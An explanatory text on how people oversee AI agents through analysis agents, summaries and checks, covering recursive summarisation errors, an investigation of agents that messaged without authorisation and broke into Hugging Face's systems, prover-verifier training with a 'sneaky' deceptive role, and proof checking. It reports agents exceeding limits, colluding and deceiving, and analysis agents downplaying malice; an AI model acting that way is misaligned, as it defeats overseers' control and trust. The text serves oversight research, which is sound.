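The engineer has far more text than she can read, whether she works from the agent's own words or from translations of its activations. She could use an analysis agent, an AI system that reads and summarises other systems' records. It works much faster than she does, but its summary is also a report from an AI system, and she has to decide how far to rely on it without having read the records herself.

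### Summaries of summaries

A long record doesn't fit in one context window, so the usual method works in stages:

1. Software splits the record into pieces that do fit.
2. An analysis agent summarises each piece.
3. It joins neighbouring summaries, summarises the result, and repeats this until one short text remains.
4. A person picks some statements from the final text and checks them against the record.

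In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used the first three steps to summarise novels with versions of GPT-3, which could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Each summary was typically five to ten times shorter than its input. The researchers wanted people to train and judge the model without reading whole books. Reading them would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive. A person compared each summary only with the text it was written from, which might itself be a set of summaries.

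People tested the finished system by reading 40 popular new books and rating its summaries of them. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its summaries of individual parts, because they contained the errors from every stage.

Some of those errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if every part were summarized accurately. A novel may show resentment growing through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary omits one of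 the book's main themes. Similarly, if a ripple on the power grid grew by 1% every hour, each hourly summary could reasonably leave it out, and the engineer would never learn of the trend.

The method makes statements easy to trace. A person can follow an isolated fact in the final summary back through the earlier summaries to the original text. To find omissions, she has to start from passages in the record and check whether their important points all reached the final summary.

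### How errors add up

Suppose each stage has the same chance *e* of distorting a statement. The losses multiply as they do with repeated compaction, so after *L* stages the share of statements that are still correct is

(1 − e)^L

If each stage makes the text ten times shorter, four stages reduce the engineer's four million tokens to 400. The results depend heavily on *e*:

| Chance of distortion at each stage | Correct after four stages | Expected errors in a final summary of 20 statements |
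|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | Fewer than one |
| 5% | 81% | About four |
| 15% | 52% | About ten |

The formula assumes that stages fail independently and never repair one another's mistakes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) provide a rough check on this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, although they studied editing, not summarising. They had 19 models change a document and then reverse the change, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. A perfect model would return the original. After one round trip, documents edited by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% for similarity to the original. If every round trip did the same proportional damage, the score after ten would be 55%, but it was 73.1%.

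Errors therefore accumulated more slowly than the formula predicts, but they still added up to serious damage. A model's score after one round trip was also a poor guide to its score after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. Laban and colleagues found that most of the damage came from occasional severe errors, which a spot-check can easily miss.

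The size of *e* for summaries depends on the task. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared 28 models, and GPT-5 scored 96.4% for faithfulness. Models that reasoned before answering wrote more complete and concise summaries, but not more faithful ones.

Combining several sources seems much harder than condensing one. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three systems in which a chain of agents searches the web and writes a report with citations. They checked sentences from each stage against what the agent at that stage had read. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. An agent that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

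These figures count missing citations as well as invented claims, and the AI judge that produced them matched human judgments on only 76% of a test sample. The systems also used different models, so the number of documents can't explain the whole gap. The engineer still has reason for caution, because every stage after the first combines several texts.

AI systems also have trouble with long records of measurements. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) tested 29 models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and 28 did worse on recordings of at least 20 hours than on those under eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol raised false alarms on only 12.1% of recordings without seizures, but it missed all the seizures in 49.3% of recordings that had them. An overseer who checked only what such a model flagged would find it fairly reliable, because they would not see what it had missed.

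### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without authorisation, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

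OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At an average of five million tokens each, one person would need about 170 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

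The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. For every section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators also read selected passages themselves. The method resembles recursive summarisation, except that each search began with a question, so a detail that was minor in its own transcript could still reach the people who needed it.

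The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. This was far less text than the investigators had to read before, but for some searches they still didn't have time to read and use much of it. Wijk and colleagues found the reports hard to understand and say that they often failed to highlight the most important findings.

They also misread some of it. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and they took it for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. A reader who made this mistake could have taken one agent's instructions for steps in a common plan. The mistake is easy to make because the word looks like ordinary English and a project phase fits many of the sentences.

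The investigators write that they do not know what some other passages mean, including "binding the forge" and "evaling expected leak". They left out one excerpt because a paraphrase would have given "a false sense of precision", and they marked doubtful parts of other paraphrases with angle brackets. The agents, however, often seemed to understand one another's messages immediately, even when the investigators thought the messages contained too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

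The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier was so unreliable at telling two kinds of activity apart that the investigators merged them. The investigators expect other errors remain, and they believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

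More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its account of one episode did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents had approved the action. A second review by the same model therefore gave little protection against this bias. Wijk and colleagues worry that their anecdotes may make the agents seem better intentioned, or more impressive and coordinated, than they were.

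About 5% of the agents under investigation were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that their analysis agents were lying, but could not rule it out. If an analysis agent describes malicious behaviour as harmless, investigators can't tell from its summary alone whether it misunderstood the behaviour or meant to mislead.

### What the investigators could check

People could confirm the answers in some of this work. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the point where each message was written. It found the exact command for 93 and a likely author for six more. With one failure in 100, the share of messages written by agents whose transcripts they lacked could be nearly 5% but is unlikely to be much higher.

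This test was useful because it could fail, and an earlier version had failed. On the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, and the search identified who wrote just three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later looked more carefully and identified who wrote three more, which shows that a failed search by an analysis agent doesn't prove that something is absent. The collection was clearly missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

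The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from occasions when an agent happened to see the current time. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main events, but not to tell which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first.

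With these checks, Wijk and colleagues felt able to say which models were involved, roughly how many agents took part, how the main events unfolded, and that the agents had worked together on large projects. They call their answers preliminary and are less confident in them than they would be for a simpler incident investigated by hand. They say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI. Their findings about who wrote what are the easiest to trust, since anyone with access can look up the messages. Their account of why the agents acted as they did depends much more on how the analysis agents chose and described the evidence.

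### Keeping the original text within reach

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-assisted analysis risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Their software places an agent's whole run on one timeline. Ordinary programs extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens each turn used and when the agent's history was compacted. Language models then label what the agent was doing, using categories that people defined in advance. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer can check it.

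The researchers tried this on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to do a machine learning project and write a paper about it. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing, but little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper might not have noticed this.

Links help more with checking a label than with finding what the labels missed. The labels can also be misleading. For example, the software classifies a sub-agent by the instructions it received, but the sub-agent may have done something else. Several models can label the same passage, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Someone has to check a sample of the labels against a human expert's.

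Another way to limit errors is to give analysis agents the original text again at later stages. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this on court documents and books of more than 100,000 tokens by giving models relevant source passages when they merged summaries. This generally worked better than merging the summaries alone. The most successful version used both summaries and passages, because the summaries covered more of the document and the passages kept the result closer to the source. The experiments used only Llama 3.1 models, which are now old.

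Hirsch and colleagues made a similar change to one of their systems, giving the agent that wrote the final report original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, although each figure has a standard error of about four points. With an excerpt, the engineer would also see the instruction about the insulators, whereas a summary might include only that the two agents "agreed a response to type-6 ripples".

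### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also try to make the original record easier to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The weaker model, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
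2. The stronger model, called the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions of both kinds.

The sneaky role learns to give wrong solutions a confident tone and a tidy layout, so the verifier can't rely on either. The verifier became harder to fool during training. People who had only a short time to check each solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful role's solutions, even though the training used no human readers. This suggests that writing solutions for a weaker AI system to check can also make them easier for people to check.

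The helpful prover, however, solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same training could produce a model that misleads its readers more effectively. An overseer would therefore need to know whether a model had learned the helpful role or the sneaky one.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* later used a related idea. Its training method cuts off one model's reasoning partway through, has several other models continue it, and rewards the first model if the others could follow its reasoning. This training raised legibility scores slightly.

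Maths problems suit these methods because each has a known answer. The grid agent's reports have no known answer, but its developer could use later events instead. A smaller model could read only the agent's report and predict whether anyone still has to visit Ashby. Rewarding the agent when these predictions are correct would encourage it to write more than "No further action". But the agent would learn to include what the smaller model needs, which may differ from what an engineer needs.

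### Explanations that respond to the reader

A model could find out what a particular reader doesn't know by talking to her. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which a model infers what its user knows and uses that to help her understand the model. They compare the model to a teacher who judges a lesson by what the pupil has learned.

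Suppose the grid agent shows the engineer two ripples and asks which is type-6. She picks the larger one and is wrong. The agent infers that she is looking at size, so it next shows her two that differ only in timing. A written definition could not have changed in response to her mistake. The conversation also gives her back the chance to ask what "as agreed" meant.

Kim and colleagues have proposed this method but not tested it. They acknowledge that a conversation may cover less than a systematic inspection of the model and depends on the model's cooperation, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes decisions about a model that might be deceptive. It is also difficult to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the explanation. If one engineer learned more than another, a researcher couldn't easily tell whether this was because of the model or because she asked better questions.

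The agent may also learn what satisfies her. If she stops asking questions once an explanation sounds right, an agent that aims to end her questions may do so without teaching her anything. She should therefore finish by sorting new ripples without the agent's help.

### What a proof checker leaves to read

People can rely on some conclusions even if nobody has understood the reasoning behind them. For example, mathematicians can write theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone can understand it.

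Computers were checking proofs too long for people to read before language models could write proofs. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that any way of dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups puts three numbers for which a² + b² = c² in the same group. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A checker can verify a Lean proof before any mathematician understands why the theorem is true. Checking doesn't explain the idea behind the proof, which mathematicians will still want to understand because it may help with other problems.

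People also have to read what the checker has certified, because the kernel checks only the formal statement of a theorem, which may differ from the manuscript's English description. A familiar formula can mean something the reader doesn't expect. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero. The reader needs to understand the statement and its definitions well enough to know that they express the claim she cares about.

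She must check the assumptions too. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them, and the kernel will accept the proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so a reader can see whether the author has added one. These checks take far less work than reading the proof, especially when the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use. They may take much more work for a new theory whose definitions run to hundreds of pages.

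Engineers can use the same approach for software. The grid agent's developer might prove that a program screening the agent's commands blocks every command that would overload the western line. The engineer would need to check that the proof used the corrected limit for the line and that its description of the grid matched the real one closely enough, but she wouldn't need to follow the proof itself. The proof wouldn't protect a crew from a damaged insulator at Ashby unless someone had included the insulators in the statement being proved.
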